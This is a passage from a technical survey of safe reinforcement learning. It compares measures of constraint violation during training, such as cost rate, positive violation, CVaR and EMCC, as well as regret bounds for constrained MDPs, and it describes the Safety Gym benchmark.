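The last four measures all rank run A first but disagree about the other two. Run B has more episodes over budget and slightly more excess cost, while run C's worst episodes have higher costs. If a single episode with a cost of 100 would wreck the robot, run B is clearly preferable to run C. If excess cost only wears the robot down, the two runs are about equally bad.

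Positive violation also depends on which cost is compared with the budget. The earlier policy, which costs 200 in every tenth episode and nothing in the others, has an expected cost within budget, so its positive violation is zero by the formula in the table. Subtracting the budget from each episode's recorded cost instead gives an average excess of 17.5 per episode. Averaging a batch of episodes before subtracting gives a figure between the two. Averaging over too long a period hides real violations, since the mean of any two neighbouring stages of run B is 25, the same as in run A.

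The score also depends on whether negative values are replaced with zero before or after summing. In its experiments, *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) subtracts the limit from each iteration's mean cost, adds up the differences over the whole run, and then replaces a negative total with zero. This is signed violation with a floor, so safe iterations still offset unsafe ones, and all three example runs would score zero. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) instead averages the overshoot during training and divides it by the budget, which would give run B a score of 0.5 and run C a score of 0.46.

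### Frequency, size and the worst episodes

An average excess combines how often a learner exceeds the budget with how far it does so. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-d)\big]=\Pr(C>d)\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\big[C-d\;\big|\;C>d\big].$$

In run B, half the episodes exceed the budget, by 25 each. In run C, 30% exceed it, by about 38 on average.

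Kwon and colleagues studied networks that adapt to a new task using the record of their earlier episodes, without changing their weights. Their figures therefore come from deployment. One task used a simulated four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit. A method called A-Lag, which extends Safe AD by making actions with a high predicted cost less likely, exceeded the budget in 18.4% of episodes, compared with 35.6% for Safe AD. However, the average excess over all episodes was about 2.2 for both methods, because A-Lag went over by about 12 each time and Safe AD by about 6. The same arithmetic applies to violations during training.

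The pattern reversed with another simulated robot. A-Lag exceeded the budget more often than Safe AD (in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3%), but by less each time (about 13 against 20). A-Lag also had the lower mean cost, so comparing only the means would miss its more frequent violations.

During training, too, the average cost does not determine the violation rate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* trained ordinary Lagrangian versions of two learning algorithms, PPO and TD3, on CarPush, a task in which a wheeled robot pushes a box. The average cost over training was 43.4 for both, but the violation rate was 68% with PPO and 81% with TD3. The PPO rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between runs, so the difference may not be a stable property of the algorithms.

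For the worst episodes, the simplest measure is the maximum, but it rests on a single event and tends to rise with the length of the run. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages a chosen worst fraction $\alpha$ instead. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes does not exceed. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 100 episodes, the estimate is the mean of the ten highest costs. If 90 episodes cost 0 and ten cost 100, the mean is 10, well within a budget of 25, and the CVaR is 100.

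One test compared final policies from five standard algorithms in PointGoal1, a task where a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian had similar mean costs, 55 and 48, but their worst tenths averaged 229 and 116. CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth averaged 139. None of the five kept its worst tenth within the budget. Each estimate uses only ten episodes per trained policy, and most of the results average three training runs, so small differences between algorithms are weak evidence.

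For a final policy, CVaR measures how bad the unlucky episodes are, since the same policy produced every episode. Over a whole training run, it also reflects changes in the policy. Run C's worst fifth consists of its first two stages, so its CVaR of 80 doesn't measure how variable the later policies were. A researcher can separate the two effects by computing CVaR within each stage, if each stage has enough episodes.

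The measures also need different data. Cost rate needs only the total cost and the number of steps, and average costs are enough to estimate signed violation. The share of episodes over budget, the worst episode and CVaR all need the cost of each episode. Tetteh and Fleming could plot only mean cost for some of their own training runs, because the logs from the OmniSafe library did not contain individual episode costs.

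### Whether harm within the budget should count

Ray and colleagues recount that before 2019, some papers compared cost curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how many times an agent entered an undesired state during training. Ray and colleagues wanted a standard number and chose the cost rate, a choice they called "nonobvious and potentially controversial".

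Their main reason was that cost rate corresponds directly to what happens in the environment, since a lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. They argued that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk, so a measure should include all cost and not only the part above the budget. For example, a robot that hits a bystander does the same harm whether or not it is still within its budget for that episode.

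Cost rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, whereas total cost grows with every additional episode. If episodes average $T$ steps, the average training episode is within the budget $d$ when $\rho_c T\le d$. For 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

Counting only the excess can lead to odd rankings. A fourth run, D, might have a cost of 0 for nine stages and 35 in the last. Its positive violation is 1 per episode, so it ranks worse than run A, which has none. But run D contains 3,500 unsafe steps and run A contains 25,000, so run D is much safer if each unsafe step injures somebody.

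Ray and colleagues conceded two weaknesses of cost rate. First, it can hide strong oscillation. A run whose cost swings widely may have the same rate as a run with a constant cost, as runs A and B do, although the swings are clearly less desirable. Second, it can mislead when runs differ greatly in length, because a long safe period can dilute early harm. If run C continued for another ten stages at a cost of 5, its cost rate would fall from 0.025 to 0.015, although the early violations would be unchanged. Positive violation per episode has the same problem and would fall from 11.5 to 5.75, while total positive violation would stay at 11,500. Comparing runs after the same number of steps avoids this problem for all of these measures.

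The argument for counting only the cost above the budget is that a designer who sets the budget at 25 has decided that a cost of 25 is acceptable. Ray and colleagues themselves defend constraints by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. If that is right, an agent that uses 20 of its 25 units to finish its task is no less safe than one that uses 5, yet it has four times the cost rate. A safe episode also cannot undo an unsafe one, so there is no reason to let the last seven stages of run C offset the first three.

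Positive violation also fits the strict requirement that every policy in the training sequence stay within the budget, because it is zero exactly when they all do. Theorists therefore use it for stronger guarantees. By contrast, a cost rate of 0.025 shows only that episodes were within budget on average.

The two positions rest on different ideas of harm, and the better measure depends on which fits the application. Gearbox wear accumulates across episodes, so the total matters and a budget per episode is little more than a planning figure. A battery that cools fully between episodes may be damaged only above a certain heat load, in which case only the excess matters. Reporting both takes little extra work, and where they disagree, the reader can see whether the harm came mostly from routine costs or from violations.

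Neither number measures how long violations lasted. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) proposes two measures based on the average cost in each epoch, a fixed portion of training. Violation frequency is the share of epochs over the limit. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. These measures would distinguish the oscillation in run B, which has many short violations, from the slow start in run C, which has a single violation lasting three stages.

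However, Belouadah and colleagues measure violation frequency only after the first 30% of training. Under that rule, run C would score zero because all its violations occur in the excluded part, while run B would exceed the limit in four of the remaining seven stages. The measure is suitable for studying whether a learner settles down, but not for recording all the harm done in training.

### Unbroken stretches of unsafe steps

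All of these measures start from the total cost of an episode, so ten unsafe steps in a row count the same as ten scattered ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the order of unsafe steps matters. They compare two paths with similar total cost around an unsafe zone. On one path the agent stays inside the zone for up to eight steps in a row, and on the other for at most three.

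They regard a long stay in the unsafe zone as worse than a few brief violations because it is likely to do more harm and is less useful for learning. An agent that repeatedly touches the edge of the zone gathers data about where the edge is, while an agent deep inside learns little about it.

Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. They calculate it separately for each third of training, so that a calm ending cannot dilute a dangerous beginning:

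1. For every trajectory (here, an episode), they find the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the trajectory.
2. For every batch of trajectories that the algorithm collects between updates, they keep the highest of these ratios.
3. From all the batches in that third of training, they select the tenth with the highest values and take the mean.

In symbols, with $m_\tau$ the longest unsafe stretch in trajectory $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ its length,

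$$M_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\big[M_D\;\big|\;M_D\ge q\big].$$

Here $D$ is a batch, and $q$ is the cutoff for the highest-scoring tenth of batches. The last step is a CVaR, applied to the lengths of unsafe stretches instead of costs. If a batch has three 50-step trajectories whose longest unsafe stretches are 2, 5 and 20 steps, the ratios are 0.04, 0.1 and 0.4, and the batch scores 0.4. An EMCC of 1 would mean that each of the worst batches contained a trajectory that was unsafe at every step.

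Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms, with three training runs (seeds) each. Two, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, are on-policy, meaning they learn only from the latest batch. Both use the same kind of trust region, and TRPO-Lagrangian combines it with a multiplier. The other three build on SAC, an off-policy algorithm that stores and reuses past experience. SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier, SAC-LB replaces the multiplier with a smooth barrier function, and WCSAC constrains the worst half of outcomes instead of the average.

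They used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and a small environment of their own called Circle2D. In Circle2D, the agent starts to the right of a circular unsafe zone and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre. The best permitted position is at the end of a corridor that enters the zone from the left, so a safe agent has to go around the edge. Episodes last 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. The zone is solid at level 0, but the agent can pass through it at levels 1 to 3. Levels 2 and 3 add dead-end notches where an agent may settle too early.

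The clearest disagreement with cost rate came from SafetyPointCircle1, a version of the circle task described earlier, with a budget of 25.

| Algorithm | Trajectories per batch | EMCC in each third of training | Cost rate | Final episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 0.17 | 74.7 |
| CPO | 20 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.29 | 0.05 | 13.2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 0.33 | 182.4 |
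| SAC-LB | 1 | 0.70, 0.27, 0.48 | 0.24 | 119.5 |
| WCSAC | 1 | 0.84, 0.56, 0.64 | 0.18 | 92.7 |

TRPO-Lagrangian had about half the cost rate of SAC-Lagrangian but a higher EMCC in every third of training. SAC-Lagrangian was unsafe on a third of its steps, but even its worst batches in the last third of training had no very long runs of unsafe steps, so its violations must have been frequent and fairly short. Eckel and colleagues conclude that TRPO-Lagrangian explored more dangerously. A reader would not infer this from the cost rate or the cost curve.

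Across the thirds of training, EMCC mostly fell for the on-policy algorithms, so their longest violations came early. The off-policy algorithms had no consistent trend. In SafetyHopperVelocity, where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC rose from 0.61 to 0.97.

### Testing EMCC

The comparison between TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian is flawed because EMCC takes the highest value in each batch and their batches differed in size. The maximum of 20 trajectories is usually higher than the value of one. Suppose two algorithms behave identically, with a ratio of 0.8 in 1% of trajectories and 0.2 in the rest. With one trajectory per batch, the worst tenth of batches averages 0.26. With 20 per batch, 18% of batches contain at least one bad trajectory, and the worst tenth averages 0.80. The same behaviour can therefore score three times as high because of batch size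 alone.

Other pairs in the same experiments avoid this problem and still suggest that cost rate and the length of violations are separate properties of a training run. WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian both used one trajectory per batch. WCSAC's cost rate was 0.18 and SAC-Lagrangian's was 0.33, yet WCSAC had the higher EMCC in every third of training. In Circle2D at level 3, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO used ten trajectories per batch there and WCSAC used one. That difference would have raised CPO's EMCC, so it doesn't explain why CPO's was lower.

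Three seeds is a small sample for a measure based on extreme values. Eckel and colleagues list only averages in their tables, with no measure of spread. They mention that in Circle2D at level 2, the SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC agents ignored the unsafe zone in some runs and avoided it in others. Gaps of 0.3 or more, as in the examples above, are probably meaningful, but gaps of a few hundredths are not.

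Circle2D also produced a case where EMCC alone is misleading. At levels 1 to 3, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to cut straight through the unsafe zone. Its final cost was about 9, almost twice the limit, and its cost rate was the highest of the five algorithms. Yet it had the lowest EMCC in the middle and last thirds of training. At level 2 this EMCC was 0.18, equivalent to nine consecutive unsafe steps in a 50-step episode. EMCC was low because each crossing was quick, even though the agent repeated it in episode after episode.

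Eckel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. If EMCC is low and steady while the cost stays above the limit, the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy. This works in their example, but EMCC cannot rank algorithms by itself because it describes how violations are distributed within an episode and doesn't measure how much cost there was.

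A single safe step is also enough to break a stretch of unsafe ones. An agent that is unsafe on every second step of a 50-step episode has a cost of 25 but a ratio of only 0.02. Another that is unsafe for five steps in a row has a cost of 5 and a ratio of 0.1, so it scores worse despite having a fifth of the cost. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem with PeakRisk, the highest share of unsafe steps in any window of 1,000 steps. The alternating agent would have a PeakRisk of 0.5, however its unsafe steps were spaced within the window. PeakRisk does depend on the window's length, because a short burst of unsafe steps barely raises the share in a long window.

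EMCC works better than the share of episodes over budget or the positive violation when episodes can end early. In SafetyHopperVelocity, an agent can have a low episodic cost because its episodes are short. If a robot exceeds the speed limit for 16 steps and falls after 20, the episode has a cost of 16 and is within budget. Fifty such episodes take 1,000 steps and have a total cost of 800. Both measures would be zero, while the ratio behind EMCC would be up to 0.8, depending on how the unsafe steps were spaced.

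Eckel and colleagues use this task to defend their measure, EMCC. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episodic cost than SAC-LB but much shorter episodes, and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weak, because the gap is small and TRPO-Lagrangian again had larger batches, of ten trajectories rather than one. Cost rate, which divides by the number of steps, also corrects for short episodes, so a researcher could get much of the same benefit by calculating it for each third of training.

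Dividing by episode length can also exaggerate violations in short episodes. A 20-step episode with 16 consecutive unsafe steps has a ratio of 0.8, while a 1,000-step episode with 400 consecutive unsafe steps has a ratio of 0.4, even though the second violation lasted 25 times as long. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, does not divide violation times by episode length, and notes that they are comparable only between attempts of similar length. It also points out that a robot that stalls early may look safe only because it never reached the dangerous part of its task, a problem that no choice of divisor solves. *SafeManip* therefore also reports coverage, which measures how much opportunity the robot had to break each rule.

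### What a 0-or-1 cost cannot show

EMCC treats longer violations as more severe, which is reasonable in some settings. A robot that stays in a hot area for a minute will probably be damaged more than one that passes through in a second. In a collision, however, one step of contact at high speed can destroy a robot, while leaning gently against a pillar for 30 steps may do no damage. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the crash has a total cost of 1 and the leaning has a total cost of 30, so every measure in this section that separates the two would rank the crash as milder.

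No measure computed from the recorded costs can recover information that the cost function left out. In the Safety Gym benchmarks, as Ray and colleagues describe them, the cost at each step is 1 if the agent does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. A step inside a hazard zone therefore counts the same as a step that knocks over a fragile vase, and a step that does both still counts as 1. The recorded costs show how often, when and for how long the agent was unsafe, but not how hard it hit something, how far it intruded into a hazard zone or whether anyone could repair the damage.

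Besides the combined cost, Safety Gym gives a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, so a researcher can count violations involving vases and hazard zones separately or weight them differently. The cost itself has to reflect physical severity, as lost kinetic energy does in the race-car experiment of Vignola and colleagues. Total cost, positive violation and CVaR then measure severity without changes to their formulas. EMCC would need a new definition, because it counts steps and would still score a light touch and a crash of the same duration equally.

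## What theory guarantees about violations while learning

Theorists measure losses during learning by regret, the total reward a learner loses over a training run compared with following the best safe policy from the start. If the best safe policy earns 10 per episode and a learner earns 4, 7 and 9 in its first three episodes, its regret is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. A bound on regret covers the whole run, whereas a proof of convergence concerns only the end of training. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, it is called sublinear, and the average loss per episode falls towards zero.

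### Signed and positive regret

A learner with a cost budget can earn too little reward or exceed the budget, so regret is measured separately for reward and for the constraint. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) defines constraint regret over $N$ episodes as either the signed violation, $\sum_{n}\big(J_c(\pi_n)-d\big)$, or the positive violation, $\sum_{n}\max\big(0,\,J_c(\pi_n)-d\big)$. Reward regret has the same two forms, with $J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_n)$ replacing the excess cost $J_c(\pi_n)-d$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the budget. The reward difference can be negative because a policy that exceeds the budget may earn more than $\pi^*$.

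Suppose the cost budget is 25 per episode. A risky policy earns a reward of 20 per episode at a cost of 50, and a cautious one has zero reward and zero cost. The best safe policy behaves each way half the time, so it earns 10 at a cost of 25. A learner that alternates between the risky and cautious policies has zero signed regret for both reward and cost after every second episode. But after 10,000 episodes it has exceeded the budget 5,000 times, and its positive constraint regret is 125,000.

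Efroni and colleagues call this error cancellation. A bound on positive regret also bounds signed regret, but a bound on signed regret allows the learner to alternate like this forever. Signed regret is a reasonable measure only when savings carry over between episodes, as with a monthly fuel allowance.

### Why linear programming gives the stronger guarantee

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for tabular problems, which have finite numbers of states $S$ and actions $A$, with episodes of $H$ steps. The agent does not know the rewards, the costs or how actions change the state. For each combination of state, action and step, it averages the costs it has seen and subtracts a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Unfamiliar actions therefore get low cost estimates, so the agent tries them, and each visit improves the estimate.

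Two of the algorithms compute the policy by linear programming, solving a new program before each episode. The variables in each program are the probabilities that the agent will be in a given state and take a given action at a given step. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these probabilities, so a standard solver can find the best policy within the budget.

Every policy chosen in this way satisfies the budget according to the algorithm's current estimate, $\hat{J}_c$. Because $\hat{J}_c(\pi_n)\le d$,

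$$\max\big(0,\,J_c(\pi_n)-d\big)\;\le\;\big|J_c(\pi_n)-\hat{J}_c(\pi_n)\big|.$$

An episode's cost can exceed the budget by no more than the error in predicting that cost. These errors shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so their sum is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. Safe episodes never offset unsafe ones in this argument, so it bounds positive regret. The only assumption is that some policy within the budget exists.

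The drawback is the amount of computation, because both versions solve a new program before every episode. The more accurate version has on the order of $S^2AH$ variables, and the smaller one has on the order of $SAH$. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion variables for the first and a million for the second. The smaller version also has a much larger constant term in its bound.

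### Why Lagrangian methods gave a weaker one

The other two algorithms use a multiplier. For a fixed multiplier, the problem has no constraint, and dynamic programming can solve it by working backwards from the last step. In each episode, the dual algorithm finds the best policy for the current multiplier, while the primal-dual algorithm only improves the policy a little, which takes even less computation. Both require that some policy keeps its cost strictly under the budget, but the learner doesn't need to know that policy.

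For these algorithms, Efroni and colleagues proved square-root bounds only on signed regret. Each episode changes the multiplier by the step size times the estimated excess, so the signed sum of those excesses is at most the multiplier's net rise divided by the step size. If the multiplier stays below a constant and the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, this sum grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$.

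Positive regret depends instead on the sum of the multiplier's increases, without subtracting its decreases. If the multiplier rises by 1 and falls by 1 a hundred times, its net change is zero but its increases total 100. An upper bound on the multiplier does not prevent this oscillation.

The problem would disappear if the policies themselves converged, but the underlying optimization theory guarantees this only for their average. Efroni and colleagues therefore believed that the gap was real and not due to a weakness in their proof. They left open whether any Lagrangian method could achieve a sublinear bound on positive regret.

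### What a square-root bound means in practice

If the constant in the bound is 1, the total positive violation is at most 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The bound on the average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total may keep growing as long as the agent learns.

Such a bound also limits how many policies can have an expected cost far over budget. If the total excess is at most 100, no more than 100 of the 10,000 policies can exceed the budget by 1 or more in expectation. However, all 10,000 could exceed it by 0.01, or a single policy could exceed it by 100.

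In general, no algorithm can guarantee that reward regret grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$. A learner that starts with a safe baseline policy can avoid violating the cost constraint altogether, but it earns less reward while learning.

### Lagrangian methods without cancellation

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) gave the first partial answer to the open question in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They used an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared excess, with a step size that grows as $n^{2.5}$, where $n$ is the episode number. The estimated excess in an episode is at most the multiplier's rise divided by the step size, and they prove that the multiplier grows at most linearly in $n$. The estimated excess therefore falls at least as fast as $n/n^{2.5}=n^{-1.5}$. The error in the cost estimates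 remains, and it gives square-root bounds on both positive regrets.

Their method needs a safe baseline policy and a known margin by which that policy stays under the budget. For a race car, the baseline could be a slow driver that never leaves the track. The agent first repeats the baseline until its cost estimates are accurate enough. The number of episodes this takes grows with the inverse square of the margin. With five states, five actions, five steps and a margin of 1, the formula gives at least 78,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms. These episodes cause no violations, but they do not improve the policy either.

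Computation is a bigger obstacle. Each policy update requires many rounds of dynamic programming. With the theorem's step sizes, the bound on the number of rounds grows as $n^5$, where $n$ is the episode number, so doubling $n$ multiplies the bound by 32.

Largely the same group then found a method that needs no baseline policy. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, add two terms of strength $\tau$ to the Lagrangian. One rewards randomness in the policy and the other penalizes large multipliers. In the notation used here, the multiplier's update becomes

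$$\lambda_{n+1}=\min\Big(\lambda_{\max},\;\max\big(0,\;(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_n+\eta\,(\hat{J}_c(\pi_n)-d)\big)\Big).$$

The factor $1-\eta\tau$ shrinks the multiplier a little in each episode, which damps the oscillation. The modified problem has a single solution, and the last policy approaches it. That solution differs slightly from the one the designer wants, so longer runs need a smaller $\tau$, which weakens the damping.

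This compromise makes the guarantee weak. Both positive regrets grow at most as $N^{0.93}$ (the exponent is 13/14, rounded). With a constant of 1, the total violation could reach about 5,200 after 10,000 episodes and 370,000 after a million. Halving the bound on the average violation would take about 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times for a square-root bound. But each update only has to evaluate the current policy, as in ordinary primal-dual methods.

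The method did better in a small experiment than its bound suggests. Müller, Alatur and colleagues generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, and made high reward tend to coincide with unsafe behaviour so that the constraint would not be easy to satisfy. They tried six settings for each algorithm, kept the best and averaged five runs. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept oscillating and exceeding the limit, while the new one settled down. The ranking depended on the measure, since the ordinary algorithm had lower signed regret and the new one had lower positive regret.

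The experiment supports the damping mechanism but does not test the theorem, because it used hand-picked settings. With the settings from the proof, a benefit would have taken many episodes to appear. A larger step size made the oscillation faster but no smaller, whereas Stooke and colleagues saw the swings shrink in Safety Gym. One possible reason is that Stooke and colleagues changed only the multiplier's step size, while the algorithm here uses the same step size for the policy and the multiplier.

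*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) closed the gap in the rate, with square-root bounds on both positive regrets. Its multiplier is set afresh each episode from the current policy's estimated cost. The multiplier is zero if that cost is within the budget and $(H+1)/\rho$ otherwise, where $\rho$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the budget. This value is high enough that an unsafe policy, after the penalty, cannot score better than the best safe policy. A very safe episode earns no credit, because its multiplier is zero. Apart from estimation error, no episode can therefore produce a gain that hides a loss in another.

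A multiplier that jumps between two values keeps changing the objective. Stradi and colleagues handle this with a policy-learning algorithm designed for losses that an adversary may change in every episode. They ran no experiments, so it is unclear how well their method works in practice.

| Method | Growth of positive violation | What it assumes | Work per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | $\sqrt{N}$ | Some policy is within budget | One large linear program |
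| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | No sublinear bound; signed violation grows as $\sqrt{N}$ | Some policy is strictly under budget | Dynamic programming or policy evaluation |
| Müller and colleagues (2023) | $\sqrt{N}$ | A known safe baseline policy and its margin | Dynamic programming, repeated up to about $n^5$ times |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | $N^{0.93}$ | Some policy is strictly under budget; the settings depend on its margin | Policy evaluation |
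| Stradi and colleagues | $\sqrt{N}$ | A known value of $\rho$, but no known safe policy | Policy evaluation and an update for each state |

These results are consistent with what Efroni and colleagues believed about the ordinary algorithm, because each new method changes how the multiplier responds to excess cost. The 2024 experiment suggests that the ordinary algorithm does keep violating the constraint.

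### Larger problems and uncounted data

Tabular bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless when the state is a camera image or continuous sensor readings. Recent work replaces the table with features, which are short lists of numbers that describe a state and an action. In a low-rank problem, the probability of each next state is the inner product of two such lists, and the bounds depend on the length of the lists instead of the number of states. Earlier methods had square-root bounds on positive violation for a closely related class of problems in which the learner knows the features beforehand.

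If the learner has to discover the features, it must try actions at random to gather suitable data. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the policies their algorithm returns from those it executes, which include this random exploration. The positive violation of the returned policies grows as $\sqrt{N}$, but only if the random exploration never decreases. Exploration would then add violations to the executed policies in proportion to $N$.

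The bound for the executed policies is also sublinear if the share of random actions falls as $n^{-1/8}$. The bound on positive violation then grows as $N^{7/8}$. With a constant of 1, that is about 3,200 after 10,000 rounds and 178,000 after a million. This is the relevant bound for a robot that explores in the real world, because only the policies it executes can cause collisions.

Even that figure omits some data collection. To reach a suitable starting state, the agent resets and follows a policy for a random number of steps, and the bound does not count these complete trajectories. With a discount factor of 0.99, a round takes about 103 steps on average, about 100 of which serve only to reach that state.

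*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, from November 2026, leaves even more trajectories out of its regret. In each round, the agent runs the current policy once and collects two more trajectories for each of the episode's $H$ steps. The regret includes only the run of the current policy, which is one of $2H+1$ trajectories, or one of 13 for the six-step task in the main experiment. Each of the other trajectories follows the previous policy to a chosen step and then takes a random action. In that task, one action in three is hazardous and has a cost of 1, so the 12 random actions can add about four units of cost per round on average, while the limit is 1 per episode.

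The paper lists this omission among its limitations. The omission matters for a physical robot, which would have to carry out every trajectory, but not if the additional data came from a harmless simulator. The theorem's $N^{3/4}$ bound also applies only to net violation, where safe rounds offset unsafe ones, so its smaller exponent is not evidence of safer learning than the $N^{7/8}$ of Zhou and colleagues.

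*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) comes closer to practical control by studying a simpler problem, the contextual bandit. In each episode, the learner sees the conditions, makes a single choice among several ready-made controllers, and observes the loss and cost at the end. Any online regression method can predict the loss and cost, and the guarantee depends on that method's total prediction error. If the error grows only logarithmically, positive violation grows as $\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

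Like Stradi and colleagues, they use a multiplier that does not depend on its past values, but theirs can take intermediate values. In each episode, the algorithm searches for the smallest multiplier (the weight on cost) that brings the predicted cost within the budget, up to a cap based on a known safety margin. The multiplier therefore does not have to build up from past violations, and safe episodes do not lower it.

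In tests on a simulated quadrotor with six controllers and a simulated building with eight thermostat schedules, the method's positive violation over ten runs was 6 to 9 times lower than that of two older methods whose weights depend on accumulated excess. On the quadrotor, the older methods took about 10,000 episodes to settle, and more than half of their violation occurred during that time. The new method settled within 1,000 episodes. After settling, the older methods' weights varied about three times as much as the new method's, and their policies crossed the budget about four times as often on the quadrotor and nine times as often in the building.

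The cap has to be high enough to allow the weight the task needs. The building task needed a weight of 0.31, and with a cap of 0.1, average discomfort stayed at almost three times the budget for the whole run. Even with a suitable cap, discomfort exceeded the budget at first, while the learner was still finding out how much discomfort each schedule caused.

### The distance to deep learning

None of the tabular theorems applies to a neural network trained on a Safety Gym task. The tabular algorithms count visits to each state, but a robot with continuous sensors almost never receives the same readings twice. Their proofs also rely on the problem being convex, which is true of tabular problems written in terms of visit probabilities but not of problems with neural network policies. Zhou and colleagues tried a neural version of one of their algorithms in Safety Gym, but their theorem assumes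 a finite set of candidate models that includes the correct one.

The constants in these bounds are large. The main term in the 2023 bound of Müller and colleagues is $\sqrt{M S A H^4 N}$, where $M$ is the largest number of states that can follow an action. With five states, five actions and five steps, it is about $280\sqrt{N}$. An agent in such a problem cannot exceed its budget by more than 5 per episode, so the bound is no tighter than this trivial limit until about 3,100 episodes have passed.

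Suppose a designer divides a Safety Gym task with 1,000-step episodes into 1,000 states, with ten actions and ten possible next states. The same term is about $3.2\times10^{8}\sqrt{N}$, and it drops below the worst possible violation only after 100 billion episodes. Including constants and logarithmic factors would change this number, but a run of 10,000 episodes is far too short for the bound to rule out any level of violation.

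## Safety Gym, its protocol and its first results

Theory gives no useful limit on how often a neural network will exceed its budget, so researchers have to count violations in experiments. Before 2019, papers used different environments and scoring methods, which made their algorithms hard to compare. In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with a standard procedure for testing constrained learners. OpenAI wanted algorithms that are safe even while they learn, and gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The code is now archived, with no updates expected, according to a copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms.

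### Three robots in a cluttered arena

The benchmark combines three robots with three tasks. Point moves on a plane, with one motor for turning and one for driving forwards and backwards. Car has two driven wheels that it must coordinate to steer. Doggo has four legs with three joints each, so it has to learn to walk as well as navigate. In the Goal task, the robot travels to a series of target areas. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push, it moves a box into a target area.

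Five kinds of object can make a step unsafe.

| Object | Unsafe event |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot enters a marked circle on the ground |
| Vase | The robot touches or moves a small, fragile block |
| Pillar | The robot touches a fixed obstacle |
| Button | The robot presses the wrong button |
| Gremlin | The robot touches a moving object |

Each pairing of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 contains no unsafe objects, so researchers can check whether an algorithm learns the task at all. Levels 1 and 2 add progressively more unsafe objects and together make up 18 constrained environments. PointGoal1, for example, is the Goal task for the Point robot at level 1. The *Goal* page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation lists eight hazards and one vase for level 1, and ten of each for level 2. At level 1, the robot can hit the vase without incurring a cost.

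The environment rearranges all objects at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorize one safe route and has to learn to recognize danger from its sensors. In the benchmark tasks, these include a simplified lidar that reports the direction and distance of nearby objects of each kind. Random layouts also make costs noisier, since the same policy may face an open layout in one episode and a crowded one in the next.

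An unsafe step has a cost of 1, whichever unsafe event occurs. Ray and colleagues described the environments as inspired by safety problems in robotics but not exact simulations of them. Achiam later wrote that Safety Gym can test whether a learning procedure works well, but that its hazards are too crude to show whether a real system is safe to deploy.

### Three scores and a ranking rule

Ray and colleagues recommended three scores: the average return of the final policy, its average episodic cost, and the cost rate over all of training. They chose the cost rate over measures that count only the cost above the budget, for the reasons discussed earlier.

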